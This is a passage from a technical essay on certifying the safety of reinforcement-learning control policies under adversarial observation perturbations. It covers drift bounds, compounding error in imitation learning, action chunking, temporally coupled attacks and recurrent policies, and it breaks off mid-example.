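In *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, Junlin Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik define safety on the true state, such as the positions of the cars, instead of specifying a set of safe actions. They argue that nobody can meaningfully define safety on the pixels of a camera image. Their policy uses one network to estimate the state from the image and a second to choose an action from that estimate.

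The TASC algorithm looks for the largest ε at which no sequence of perturbations can lead to an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. At each observation, it bounds the error of the state estimate, then bounds the action values over all estimates within that error. These bounds give a set that contains every action the adversary could cause. TASC simulates each action in the set and repeats the process at the resulting states, building a tree of possible futures. If the whole tree contains no unsafe state, TASC certifies that ε and tries a larger one.

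The certificate is sound if the action bounds are sound, but it depends on several assumptions. The environment must be deterministic and the starting state known. Whoever computes the certificate must be able to simulate the result of any action in any state, including the image the camera would then record, and to recognise an unsafe state on reaching it. Training also requires access to the true state. According to the paper, much of the work on verifying dynamical systems assumes more, either a full model of the dynamics or a particular structure in them.

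The TASC experiments covered three simulated driving tasks, over horizons of 5, 10 and 15 steps. A state counted as unsafe if the car collided or came within one distance unit of another vehicle. Neither ordinary training nor basic adversarial training produced meaningful safety certificates. The best overall combination of certified safety and normal reward came from a hybrid that adds RADIAL's loss to a separate penalty on errors in the state estimate.

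TASC searched less than 5% of the full tree in all cases, and less than 0.001% of it at 15 steps. These percentages are weak evidence of efficiency, because the search had a cap of 500 nodes. With five actions, for example, a full tree of 15 steps has about 30 billion endpoints, so any search with that cap would cover a tiny fraction of it. The search rarely reached the cap, which is more informative. Either most observations allowed very few actions, or TASC soon found an unsafe state and stopped. Fifteen steps is also a short horizon, and the other vehicles in the main highway task drove at constant speed.

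### The case for invariance

Certifying that an action is unchanged avoids most of these requirements. Wu and colleagues define a certified radius using only the policy and the perturbation, so an engineer can compute it without a specification or a simulator. Such a certificate also preserves whatever safety the clean policy has, including kinds that nobody has managed to write down. For example, courtesy towards cyclists is hard to formalise, but if a driving policy has learned it and its action doesn't change under attack, the policy will still be courteous.

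Clavière and colleagues offer some support for this view. They argue that one can rarely write a correct and complete specification of a network's intended behaviour, because that behaviour usually exists only as a set of examples. They draw a different conclusion, though, and propose specifying the whole system, where the requirement can be as short as "no collision". For ACAS Xu, then, the specification is easy to write, and most of the work is finding out where each advisory leads.

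Invariance also lets one team test the clean policy and another certify that small errors don't change its actions. The result can only be as strong as the tests. If invariance certificates covered every step of Bak and Tran's random encounters, the collision rate under attack would remain one in 88,000. That would be useful to know about sensor errors, but it wouldn't prove the policy safe, and the rate wouldn't hold if an intruder chose the encounter deliberately.

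The same limit applies whenever the standard is agreement with a reference. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a hybrid for ACAS Xu that stores some of the original table's entries in boxes. If an input falls inside a box, the system returns the table's advisory. Otherwise, it runs the network. The hybrid can correct the network's departures from the table but not errors in the table. Teuber and colleagues report that earlier work had shown the original ACAS X proposal to be unsafe.

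If the clean action at a state is safe and no allowed error can change it, a safe-action certificate also holds there. This helps TASC, because its tree branches only where more than one action is possible. One then needs to know the consequences of the actions in the clean run, which ordinary testing already covers, and of the alternatives at steps where the action can change.

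## How far can small action changes move the state?

When actions are continuous, there are too many alternatives to simulate them all. An action-deviation certificate limits the change at each step to η, but the changes can add up. If the cruise control's acceleration is wrong by 0.2 m/s² for ten seconds and nothing corrects it, the car ends up ½ × 0.2 × 10² = 10 metres from where it should be. Depending on how well the policy reacts to the gap, it can remove most of this error as it arises or make it larger.

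### The drift bound

Two constants, B and L, are enough to bound the drift. If two actions taken in the same state differ by some amount, the next states differ by at most B times that amount. If the policy runs in closed loop without interference from two states a distance d apart, the next states are at most Ld apart.

Let dₜ be the drift at step t. The attacked run is in some state s′ₜ, and the adversary shows the agent a false observation. If the agent had seen s′ₜ correctly, both runs would have followed the same closed loop from states dₜ apart, so they would now be at most Ldₜ apart. The false observation changes the action by at most η, which moves the next state by at most Bη more. Therefore

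dₜ₊₁ ≤ L·dₜ + Bη.

Both runs start in the same state, so after T steps

d_T ≤ Bη(1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1)) = Bη(L^T − 1)/(L − 1).

Suppose that Bη = 0.01.

- If L is below 1, the drift stays below Bη/(1 − L) however long the episode is. For L = 0.9 this limit is 0.1.
- If L equals 1, the formula becomes BηT, because past errors neither shrink nor grow. After 100 steps the drift can be 1.
- If L is above 1, old errors grow while new ones arrive. For L = 1.1 the bound after 100 steps is 1,378.

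In a random environment, the same bound holds for two runs with the same random events, provided that B and L hold for every possible set of those events.

A drift bound guarantees safety if the clean run always stays farther than that bound from every unsafe state. If the gap to the lorry never falls below 10 metres in the clean run and the drift is at most 3 metres, the gap under attack is always at least 7 metres.

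For action-invariance certificates, certifying the states of the clean run was enough. The drift bound uses the certificate at s′ₜ, where the attacked run actually is, so certificates must hold throughout a tube around the clean trajectory. The width of the tube depends on η, and η must hold across the tube. To avoid circularity, an engineer can pick a radius r, certify η for every true state within r of the clean ones, and check that the drift bound stays below r up to step T. As long as the drift has not exceeded r, the certificate applies and keeps the drift within r at the next step too.

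Certifying larger balls around the clean states, instead of using the tube, can make the bound useless. This approach treats drift as extra observation error, so it also counts the policy's corrections as errors.

### Two gains

Suppose that the state is a single number x, which the policy should keep near zero, and that

x′ = 1.05x + u,

where x′ is the next state and u the action. Without control, x grows by 5% per step. The policy sees x with an error of up to 0.1 and takes u = −k times the observed x, where the gain k sets how strongly it reacts. The error changes the action by at most 0.1k, so η = 0.1k. Here B = 1 and, for gains up to 1.05, L = 1.05 − k.

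| Gain k | Largest action change η | L | Largest drift after 100 steps | Largest drift after 300 steps | Clean state after 100 steps, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.00 |
| 0.06 | 0.006 | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| 0.02 | 0.002 | 1.03 | 1.2 | 473 | 19 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.05 | 0 | 0 | 132 |

An adversary can reach these drifts by using the largest error with the same sign at every step.

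Although the policy with k = 0.02 has a certificate 25 times tighter than the one with k = 0.5, its state can drift much further over a long trajectory. Its drift is smaller for the first 33 steps but can reach 1.2 by step 100 and 473 by step 300. At k = 0.5, the drift always stays below 1/9, or about 0.111.

The comparison favors k = 0.5 somewhat, since the closed loop at k = 0.02 is unstable even without any error. Starting from 1, the clean run reaches 19 after 100 steps, which ordinary testing would reveal. But the ranking can also reverse when the closed loop is stable. At k = 0.06 the clean run returns to zero and the certificate is still eight times tighter than at k = 0.5, yet the drift can approach 0.6. The policy's weak reaction keeps η small but also makes it slow to correct past drift.

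At k = 0 the policy does nothing. Its action never changes, so it has an action-invariance certificate at every state, and its drift is zero, as the induction requires. But |x| grows without bound from any nonzero starting point. A training method that rewards small η and little else could produce such a policy.

The same example shows how the larger balls around clean states can overestimate drift. At k = 0.5, the action under attack can differ from the clean action by 0.5(d + 0.1) when the drift is d. If all of this difference is treated as error, the bound on drift becomes 1.55d + 0.05 at the next step and reaches 7.2 after ten steps. The true limit is 0.111, because most of the difference is the policy pushing x back.

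Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, finds a related trade-off in robots whose motor controllers pull each joint towards a position chosen by the policy. The bound on failures depends on the policy's error on held-out data multiplied by how much the controller amplifies it, so ranking controllers by the policy's error alone can give the wrong order. In Seo's basic model, stiffer controllers amplify errors more, so a stiffer controller isn't always better.

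### Incremental stability

L compares two runs over a single step, which can be far too pessimistic. Suppose that the state has two coordinates, with

p′ = 0.5p + 2v and v′ = 0.5v.

A difference of 1 in v becomes a difference of 2 in p one step later, so L is above 2, and after 20 steps the drift bound is about 3 million times Bη. But the difference in v halves at every step, and the difference in p soon shrinks too. Adding up the largest effect each error can have at every later step shows that the drift never exceeds about 9.2 times Bη.

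Control theorists use incremental input-to-state stability to allow for such temporary growth. In the exponential form used by Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, a system has this property if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1 such that any two runs, with any starting states and any inputs, satisfy

‖xₜ₊₁ − x′ₜ₊₁‖ ≤ Cρᵗ‖x₁ − x′₁‖ + Σ Cρ^(t−j)‖uⱼ − u′ⱼ‖,

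where the sum runs over the steps j = 1 to t, and x′ and u′ now denote the states and inputs of the second run. The effect of every difference, whether in the starting state or in an input, eventually dies out at the rate ρ.

For an observation attack, the system is the closed loop, and the input is the change in action that the false observation causes. Both runs start in the same state and each change is at most η, so the drift never exceeds Cη/(1 − ρ). This bound does not grow with the length of the episode, but C/(1 − ρ) can be large, so the drift is not necessarily small.

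Closed-loop stability differs from open-loop stability, which is the stability of the system without control. The system x′ = 1.05x + u is unstable without control, but the policy u = −0.5x stabilises it. The system x′ = 0.9x + u is stable without control, but the policy u = −2x turns it into x′ = −1.1x, which is unstable. If the closed loop is not stable everywhere, an engineer who knows the dynamics may still find a robust invariant set that confines every attacked run.

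### Compounding error in imitation learning

Action errors also accumulate without an attacker. In imitation learning, a policy learns to copy an expert, such as a human driver, from recorded demonstrations. Its small mistakes take it to states the expert never visited, where it has no examples to follow and may make larger mistakes. Researchers call this compounding error and have studied how quickly it grows with H, the number of steps in the task.

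If the actions come from a finite list, the imitator's expected extra loss grows at most quadratically with the number of steps, H, as Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Suppose that, in states the expert visits, the imitator chooses a wrong action with probability at most q per step, and that the loss at each step is between 0 and 1. The chance of any mistake in H steps is at most Hq. The two runs are identical until the first mistake, and after it the imitator's extra loss is at most H. The expected extra loss is therefore at most H²q. For H = 100 and q = 0.0001, this is 1 out of a possible 100.

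The argument depends on the imitator matching the expert exactly at most steps. Simchowitz and colleagues show why an imitator can't expect to do this with continuous actions. Even for a smoothly varying function of one variable, a learner with n examples can reduce its error to about 1/n but will almost never match the value exactly, so q is 1 and the bound is useless.

Rounding actions to a finite list doesn't solve the problem, because the rounding error can also compound. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) concludes that without strong enough open-loop stability, small deviations can accumulate into an unbounded error.

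### Exponential growth in stable systems

The main theorem of Simchowitz and colleagues shows that the problem is not confined to the proof technique. Its assumptions seem favourable to the learner:

- The dynamics are deterministic and smooth, and they are incrementally stable both without control and with the expert in control.
- The expert is also deterministic and smooth.
- The learner has n demonstrations, but it doesn't know the dynamics and cannot experiment.
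- The imitator is "simple", which means that it uses only the current state, its average action varies smoothly with that state, and any randomness it adds is the same in every state.

The theorem gives a family of such problems, on all of which a learner can reduce its error on the expert's states to some small δ that shrinks as n grows. But every learning method that produces simple imitators has, on at least one of these problems, an expected extra loss when the imitator is run of at least a constant times 1.05^H · δ, up to a ceiling set by how smooth the imitator is. The factor 1.05^H is about 132 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. This holds whether the method copies actions directly or also uses information about rewards.

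In the proof, the learner faces one of two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert stabilises its own system but would destabilise the other, and the demonstrations look the same in both. Near the origin, the relevant coordinates are x₁ and x₂, and the demonstrations there only include states with x₁ = 0, so the learner can see how the expert responds to x₂ but not to x₁.

In the first system, x₁ would grow without its interaction with x₂. The expert's response to x₂ cancels this interaction, so an imitator that copies the response also removes what stabilizes x₁. The imitator must then stabilize x₁ with its own response, a·x₁. With one choice of the construction's constants, each step multiplies x₁ by 1.25 + a in the first system and by a − 0.94 in the second. These two factors are 2.19 apart, so they cannot both lie between −1 and 1. For any a, x₁ grows by at least 9% per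 step in one of the two systems.

Error growth also requires an initial error. In a separate region of the state space, the expert uses a complicated function to bring the state to exactly zero in one step. The learner can only approximate this function, so the imitator misses zero by about δ in the direction of x₁. Taking no action would be safe, since both systems are stable without control, but it would not imitate the expert.

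Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a four-dimensional version with 8,192 demonstrations and runs of up to 32 steps. The expert keeps x₁ at zero, so any movement of x₁ is the imitator's error. During training, the imitator's error on held-out demonstrations fell while its error when controlling the system rose. Random actions caused larger errors than the learned policies at first but eventually smaller ones than any of them, because the effects of random actions died out. The researchers designed the system to be difficult, so the simulation supports the mechanism but cannot show how common it is.

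A further theorem shows that if the system may be unstable without control, even imitators that are not simple can suffer errors of order 2^H · δ, again up to a ceiling. Another shows that if the demonstrations are instead spread widely enough around the expert's usual path, copying them directly works, and the bound on the extra cost grows only in proportion to H.

### Action chunking

The theorem leaves open whether imitators that are not simple can do better when the system is stable. One such imitator, already common in robotics, uses action chunking, in which the policy observes the state once and then carries out several actions without looking again. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove that chunking can prevent compounding error if the system is incrementally stable without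 control, although control engineers usually warn against acting without feedback for long. They assume that the imitator plans each chunk with a model, possibly a wrong one, and that its policy would stabilise the system in that model. If the chunks are long enough, the real closed loop is also stable, and the error over the whole trajectory is at most a constant times the error on the demonstrations, for any H.

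The earlier system x′ = 0.9x + u shows how this works. Suppose that an imitator has the incorrect model x′ = 2.5x + u and uses u = −2x, which would halve x at every step if the model were right. In reality, x is multiplied by −1.1. If the imitator plans k actions ahead with its model and carries them all out, each chunk multiplies the real x by

5 · 0.5^k − 4 · 0.9^k.

For k = 4 the factor is −2.3, which is worse than choosing one action at a time. The closed loop is stable from k = 14, where the factor is −0.91, and for k = 20 the factor is −0.49. A larger k gives the system's own damping more time to shrink the error before the imitator reacts to it again.

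Experiments by Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues are consistent with the role of stability. In a simulated task where a robot arm hangs up a tool, executing slightly longer chunks of actions greatly increased the success rate. The policy in that task controls the position of the robot's hand, and a fast low-level controller makes the system stable. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without such a controller, chunking severely hurt performance. It helped instead to add noise to the expert's movements while recording the actions the expert intended, so that the demonstrations included recoveries from small errors.

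Later work suggests that stability is only part of the explanation. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, consider systems in which a difference in the state or action does not grow in one step, and policies whose actions differ by no more than the states do. If the policy reacts at every step, L can be 2, with 1 from the system and 1 from the policy's reaction, and they prove that the error can grow as 2^H. With chunks of k actions, a difference d at the start of a chunk affects all k actions and is at most (k + 1)d at the end, so the growth is at most of order (k + 1)^(H/k). For H = 100 and k = 10, this reduces the factor from about 10³⁰ to about 3 × 10¹⁰, which is still too large to give a useful guarantee.

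Lazzati and colleagues prove the same bound for a policy that chooses a new action at every step but bases it on an old observation, so the improvement doesn't require making fewer decisions. On 90 simulated tasks from the Libero benchmark, these delayed policies succeeded in 94.0% of attempts, compared with 89.2% for chunking and 68.9% for ordinary single-step policies. On the tool-hanging task, however, delayed policies succeeded in only 51.6% of attempts, compared with 75.2% for chunking. Lazzati and colleagues attribute much of the remaining difference to chunked policies acting like a combination of several predictors. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) also finds that compounding error matters, especially when there are few demonstrations, but that it doesn't alone determine how many actions a robot should carry out before observing again.

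The stability the theory assumes may also be uncommon. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, changed a single action in twelve simulated manipulation tasks, replayed the remaining actions and measured whether the difference grew or shrank. Over 24 steps, the difference clearly shrank in at most 5.5% of the states in any test condition, clearly grew in 3% to 31%, and did neither in most. Over eight steps, it clearly grew in 40% to 85%. The difference typically jumped at first and then levelled off. Letting the policy react at every step rarely made it shrink either.

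If these measurements are representative, a drift bound that uses one value of L for every state will often be loose, because L has to be large enough to cover the initial jump and the bound then applies that growth at every step, even where the real difference would have levelled off. L will also rarely be below 1 throughout the tube. But the levelling off doesn't guarantee protection against an attacker, because each of Goyal's tests introduces one error, while an attacker can introduce a new one at every step.

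### Does the analogy with observation attacks hold?

An imitator's mistake and a false observation both change an action, and the same change has the same effect on the state in either case, so the upper bounds for imitation also apply to false observations. Simchowitz and colleagues use a lemma that if the imitator differs from the expert by at most (1 − ρ)r/C at every state within r of the expert's path, then the imitator's run stays within r of that path. Replacing this difference with η gives the tube condition for certificates. For the gain of 0.5, with C = 1 and ρ = 0.55, this condition gives the same drift limit of 1/9.

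A certificate's η is a worst case over every allowed observation. Imitation learning usually lacks such a guarantee, because training error is averaged over the expert's states and a low value is little evidence about nearby states. If the certificates hold throughout the tube and the closed loop is incrementally stable there, no attacker within the per-step budget can make the drift grow exponentially.

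Unlike an attacker's error, imitation error comes from the learned policy itself. A deterministic imitator therefore makes the same mistake whenever it returns to the same state, whereas an attacker can choose a different error each time. Researchers also compare an imitator with the expert, but compare an attacked policy with its own clean run.

The lower bound of Simchowitz and colleagues does not carry over to certifying a finished policy, because it depends on a learner that cannot tell which of two systems it faces. They point out that a learner who knew the dynamics could avoid compounding errors by considering only policies that stabilise the system. Someone who certifies a finished policy may know the dynamics, and in any case has only one closed loop to examine. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect observation attacks to cause exponential drift in general.

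The theorem does give a reason to be careful with certified policies trained by imitation. In its hard systems, a simple imitator can have an unstable closed loop even though its action varies smoothly with the state. Its certificates could then be as tight as those of the policy with a gain of 0.02, and the error from a false observation would grow as an imitation error does. An engineer can check for this without simulating an attack, by running the policy from pairs of slightly different starting states. If the runs separate, small action errors will probably grow too. If they converge, that is encouraging, but it proves nothing about states the test did not visit.

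## What changes when perturbations persist over time?

Errors add up when they keep pushing the same way, but do little harm when they cancel out from one step to the next. Suppose each step's error shifts a car sideways by 0.01 metres and nothing corrects its position. After 100 errors to the left, the car is 1 metre off course. If the errors alternate between left and right, it is never more than 0.01 metres off. If each error goes left or right at random, the car is typically about 0.1 metres off after 100 steps, because the total of random errors typically grows only with the square root of their number.

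A per-step budget treats these three sequences alike, as does the episode budget of Li and colleagues, which adds up the sizes of the perturbations regardless of direction.

A policy that corrects its position changes these numbers and can reverse their order. In the earlier system x′ = 1.05x + u, again with a reading error of up to 0.1, a gain of k = 0.5 brings x smoothly back towards zero. A gain of 1.8 overcorrects, multiplying x by −0.75 at each step and so flipping its sign. The table gives the size of the drift after many steps.

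| Gain k | Constant error | Random signs (typical) | Alternating error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 1.8 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.72 |

At k = 1.8, alternating errors match the timing of the policy's own overcorrections and amplify them. Persistent errors are therefore the worst case for a closed loop that returns smoothly to its target, but not for one that overshoots.

Physical sensors often produce persistent errors, such as those from a camera mounted at a slightly wrong angle. *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand* (2026) tests such errors on policies that control a robot hand using estimates of where the parts are. With random noise of 3 cm, three times the training level, performance on both tasks stayed above 60%. With large constant offsets added for the whole episode, performance on one task fell below that of a policy that did not sense the parts at all. Because the offset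 came on top of the noise, the total error was also larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of persistence.

### Temporally coupled perturbations

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, argue that the usual threat model allows unrealistic sequences. An adversary could make the wind blow hard to the southeast at one step and to the northwest at the next. They call a sequence of perturbations p₁, p₂, … temporally coupled if it satisfies two conditions at every step t:

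‖pₜ‖ ≤ ε and ‖pₜ₊₁ − pₜ‖ ≤ ε̄.

The first condition keeps the perturbation within the usual norm ball, and the second limits how much it can change in one step. With ε̄ = ε/5, an adversary needs ten steps to move a single coordinate from +ε to −ε. The second condition has no effect once ε̄ reaches 2ε, because two points in the ball are never more than 2ε apart.

The definition allows persistent errors but doesn't require them, because a constant error and zero error both satisfy the second condition for any ε̄.

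Other definitions of coupling can be much looser. In *TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), the limit on changes grows at each step by a fraction α of the previous perturbation's size. If an attacker always uses the full budget ε and α is 0.1, the limit passes 2ε within 20 steps, and from then on only the norm ball restricts the attacker.

### Do existing certificates cover them?

A sound proof that covers every perturbation sequence in the norm ball also covers sequences coupled over time, since those stay inside the ball. If an action-invariance certificate holds at every state of the clean run, neither a constant nor an alternating error within ε changes any action. The drift bound and a robust invariant set also remain valid under coupled errors, because both already allow for the worst permitted error at every step.

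*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls its attack temporal, but each perturbation still has an ℓ2 norm of at most ε, so an ℓ2 certificate with a radius of at least ε covers it.

Xu and colleagues rely on the same inclusion when they train agents against coupled attacks. They estimate the worst-case cost of unsafe behaviour by considering, separately at each step, every action that some observation in the ball could cause, so the estimate also allows for uncoupled attacks.

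Whether errors persist matters when a certificate cannot prove the whole trajectory safe. Suppose the car from the first example leaves its lane once it is 0.5 metres off course. An action-deviation certificate may correctly limit each error's effect to 0.01 metres, but the drift bound over 100 steps is then 1 metre, which does not rule out a departure. If an engineer tested the policy with random errors, it would look very safe, because the car would leave its lane in fewer than one run in a million, but a constant error would take the car out of its lane in 50 steps.

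The same problem affects any policy whose robustness rests on tests alone, since the attackers in the test may have missed a damaging sequence.

### GRAD

Liang and colleagues developed a training method, GRAD, that treats robustness as a game between the agent and an adversary. Training an agent against one adversary can leave it weak against others, so GRAD keeps a growing collection of policies for each side:

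1. Estimate the average return for every pairing of an agent policy with an adversary policy.
2. From these results, compute an equilibrium, which is a pair of random mixtures such that neither side gains by switching to another policy in its collection.
3. Train a new agent policy against adversaries drawn from the adversary's mixture, and add it to the collection.
4. Train a new adversary against agents drawn from the agent's mixture, and add it too.
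5. Repeat until new policies bring almost no improvement for either side.

This process provably reaches an approximate equilibrium of the full game if episodes have finite length and there are finitely many actions. The proof doesn't cover the experiments, which use continuous actions. Even where the proof applies, it concerns expected return and doesn't certify individual trajectories.

The experiments use five robots from the physics simulator MuJoCo: Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid. Liang and colleagues took the value of ε for each task from earlier work. They set ε̄ to ε/5, or to ε/10 in some of the smaller tasks, and found that this choice changed the final results by no more than 5%.

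For each method, they trained agents with ten random seeds and reported the one with the median result under attack. They then trained new attackers from scratch against each finished agent, so every agent faced at least some attackers it had not met before. The attacker, PA-AD, learns which way to push the agent's action and then computes a false observation that pushes it that way. Returns are averages over 100 episodes.

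The comparison included three other training methods. PA-ATLA-PPO alternates between training the agent and training an uncoupled attacker, and a variant uses a coupled attacker instead. WocaR-PPO trains without an attacker and estimates the worst return that perturbations could cause. Under coupled attacks on the observations, GRAD's average return was 45% higher than that of the strongest of these baselines. The WocaR-PPO agent tended to fall to one side under these attacks, as one would expect if a persistent error kept tilting it the same way.

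GRAD also did better when the adversary changed the agent's actions instead of its observations. On Humanoid, its lead was 17% under uncoupled attacks and 40% under coupled ones. When the adversary could change both actions and observations, GRAD led by at least 10% on every task under coupled attacks.

In another test, each perturbation had to stay close to the average of the previous ten, a rule that was not used in GRAD's training.

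| Task | PA-ATLA-PPO | WocaR-PPO | GRAD | GRAD's lead over the better baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,334 | 2,256 | 2,869 | 23% |
| Walker2d | 2,137 | 2,619 | 3,134 | 20% |
| HalfCheetah | 3,669 | 4,228 | 4,439 | 5% |
| Ant | 2,689 | 3,229 | 3,617 | 12% |
| Humanoid | 1,573 | 2,017 | 2,736 | 36% |

These results are good evidence that GRAD's agents are harder to attack, but weaker evidence of why. GRAD trained for 10 million steps on the three smaller tasks and 20 million on Ant and Humanoid, while the ATLA baselines trained for 2 million and 10 million respectively, so some of GRAD's lead may come from longer training. A better test would give every method the same number of steps and count falls, since you can't tell from a return of 2,869 how often the robot fell.

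### Why a restricted attacker can do more damage

Liang and colleagues also varied ε̄ while attacking a trained WocaR-PPO agent. The attack worked well at ε̄ = 0.02, but the agent's return rose as they relaxed the limit.

Raising ε̄ allows new perturbation sequences and removes none, so the lowest return an attacker can force either falls or stays the same. If the measured return rises by more than sampling noise, the attackers trained with the looser limit failed to find the most damaging sequences available to them.

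Liang and colleagues suggest that the restriction makes good attacks easier to find by reducing the search space. The lane example shows how this could work. A learning attacker starts by trying more or less random perturbations. If it picks left or right independently at each step, its pushes mostly cancel, and the car typically ends up 0.1 metres off course after 100 steps. A coupled attacker might instead start with no push and randomly shift its push left or right by 0.002 metres at each step, up to the same limit of 0.01 metres. Its pushes tend to keep their direction for a while, and the car typically ends up about 0.37 metres off course. These larger effects give the coupled attacker more to learn from at the start, although the best attack is a constant push in both cases.

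Since the usual threat model also allows coupled attacks, their results should count towards the agent's ordinary robustness score. If an agent scores 3,000 against uncoupled attackers and 2,000 against coupled ones with the same ε, its worst-case return at that ε is at most 2,000.

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, also reports a comparison in which attacks that applied the same perturbation to every frame degraded agents more than attacks that chose a perturbation for each frame. The second kind of attacker is less restricted and could repeat one perturbation throughout, so with equal limits it should do at least as well.

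However, coupling doesn't always help the attacker. Xu and colleagues tested four kinds of agent on four simulated driving and rolling tasks, and an uncoupled attacker caused higher safety costs than their coupled one in most of the 16 combinations. But the coupled attacker had the additional goal of lowering the reward, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coupling.

The coupled attacker in that experiment was far from optimal against TCRL, the paper's own method. TCRL agents earned more reward under its attack than without any attack on all four tasks (about 900 instead of 760 on one of them), and their safety costs rose only slightly. The attacker would have come closer to its goal by leaving the observations unchanged. Xu and colleagues credit TCRL's defence for the high rewards, but a weak attacker would explain them at least as well.

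Robustness claims have failed for this reason before. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) reports that early methods trained policies to react smoothly to small perturbations but lacked a practical way to build an attacker that considers long-term reward. These policies then proved not robust enough against stronger attacks. Researchers now often freeze the finished agent and train a dedicated adversary against it, as *UACER* (2025) does for its final evaluation. *STA* (Xiong and Chang, 2026) still describes most attacks on reinforcement learning agents as perturbing each step independently, but it also describes a growing body of work on correlated perturbations.

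The return under even a well-trained adversary is only an upper bound on the worst-case return, while a certificate gives a lower bound. Where the two bounds are far apart, one can try coupled attackers with several values of ε̄, starting with constant errors, which take little compute to test because the attacker chooses only one perturbation for the whole episode.

### Using coupling to tighten a guarantee

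Knowing that errors change slowly can also help the defender. If some error sequences in the ball are physically impossible, a proof can leave them out, and the remaining worst case may be much milder.

How much a limit on the error's rate of change helps depends on the closed loop. In the system with two gains, suppose the reading error is at most 0.1 and changes by at most 0.02 per step. At k = 1.8, the largest possible drift falls from 0.72 to about 0.165, because the error can no longer swing from one extreme to the other in one step. The worst remaining sequence alternates between 0.08 and 0.1. At k = 0.5, the largest drift stays at 0.11, because the worst error was already constant.

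A controller can gain more by estimating the error and correcting for it. *Less Conservative Robust Reference Governors and Their Applications* (Castroviejo-Fernandez, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to disturbances that act on a system alongside its controls, such as a deflection of an aircraft's elevator that the controller did not command. A reference governor is a program that adjusts the commands sent to a controller, such as a target altitude, whenever following them could violate a safety constraint. If it has to allow for the largest disturbance at every moment, few or no commands may count as safe.

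Their controller estimates the disturbance from sensor readings and subtracts the estimate from its control input. The remaining error then depends on how fast the disturbance changes, not on how large it is. For example, if the estimation error shrinks by 20% per step and the disturbance can reach 1 but changes by at most 0.01 per step, the limit on the error approaches 0.01/0.2 = 0.05. The governor then has to allow for about 0.05 instead of 1. The estimate is poor at the start, so the governor uses safe sets that change as the estimate improves. The proof requires a known linear model and a correct limit on how fast the disturbance changes.

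*Robust reduced-order model predictive control using peak-to-peak analysis of filtered signals* (2025) applies a related idea to controllers that plan with a simplified model. The method filters out the constant part of the model's error, so the error bound shrinks to zero once the system settles. In one example, the full method's bounds were about 10,000 times less conservative than those of two earlier approaches.

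False observations can be harder to correct than disturbances. If a radar always overstates the gap to the lorry by half a metre, its readings are the same as those of a correct radar behind a lorry half a metre further ahead. More data from that radar can't reveal the offset, so the proof still has to allow for all of it. A second sensor, such as a camera, might reveal it.

Coupling also makes the worst case harder to compute. When perturbations at different steps are independent, an algorithm can find the worst one for each state separately and work backwards through the episode. With coupling, the perturbations available at one step depend on the perturbation at the step before. For a fixed policy that reacts only to the current observation, adding the previous perturbation to the state restores the step-by-step calculation, but this doubles the number of dimensions if the adversary can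 perturb every coordinate. Uncertain dynamics create a similar difficulty. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that the standard recursive method does not work for general coupled uncertainty.

The tighter guarantee fails if an error breaks the rate limit. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) gives degraded camera calibration and a damaged temperature sensor as examples of how sensors change after deployment. A rate limit may be reasonable for the camera, but damage can change a sensor's reading abruptly in a single step. An attacker who controls the sensor's output has no reason to change it slowly, unless a monitor rejects sudden jumps. The full ball is therefore the safer assumption for a security claim, while a rate limit suits errors whose physical cause the engineer understands.

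*Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) argues that an agent that detects patterns in the falsified observations can potentially earn more reward than any memoryless policy, which depends only on the current observation. Most earlier work, it notes, assumes memoryless policies. But when an agent learns from past observations, earlier falsifications also affect its later decisions.

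## Does a certificate hold for a policy with memory?

Agents need memory when a single observation leaves out something that matters. One frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, and a radar that measures only distance gives the gap to the lorry but not how fast the gap is closing. A policy that remembers earlier observations can recover this information.

The simplest way to give a policy memory is to stack frames, where the agent stores the last few observations and feeds them all to an ordinary network. A recurrent network updates a set of stored numbers, its memory, at every step, so it can carry information for much longer. A transformer reads a long window of past observations at once and computes a weight for each. With any of these designs, a false reading can still affect the agent's actions after the sensor is correct again.

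### How the induction fails

A recurrent policy consists of two maps. One updates the memory m with the new observation o, and the other chooses the action a from the updated memory:

mₜ = u(mₜ₋₁, oₜ) and aₜ = g(mₜ).

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) uses a single function that takes the observation and the old memory and returns both the action and the new memory.

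For a memoryless policy, the induction over steps requires only that the clean and attacked runs be in the same true state. For a policy with memory, the two runs must also have the same memory. Suppose they agree on both, and the adversary then shows the agent a false reading. The certificate guarantees that the action stays the same, so the next true state is the same too. But the false reading has also entered the agent's memory, which now differs from the memory in the clean run. The next certificate is calculated with the clean memory, so it does not cover the memory the attacked agent now has.

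The induction would still work if each certificate also proved that the memory stays exactly the same. A certificate can't prove this for a memory made of real numbers, because almost any change in the reading changes the memory slightly.

### A leaky memory

Suppose that the memory is a single number, updated by

m′ = 0.9m + o,

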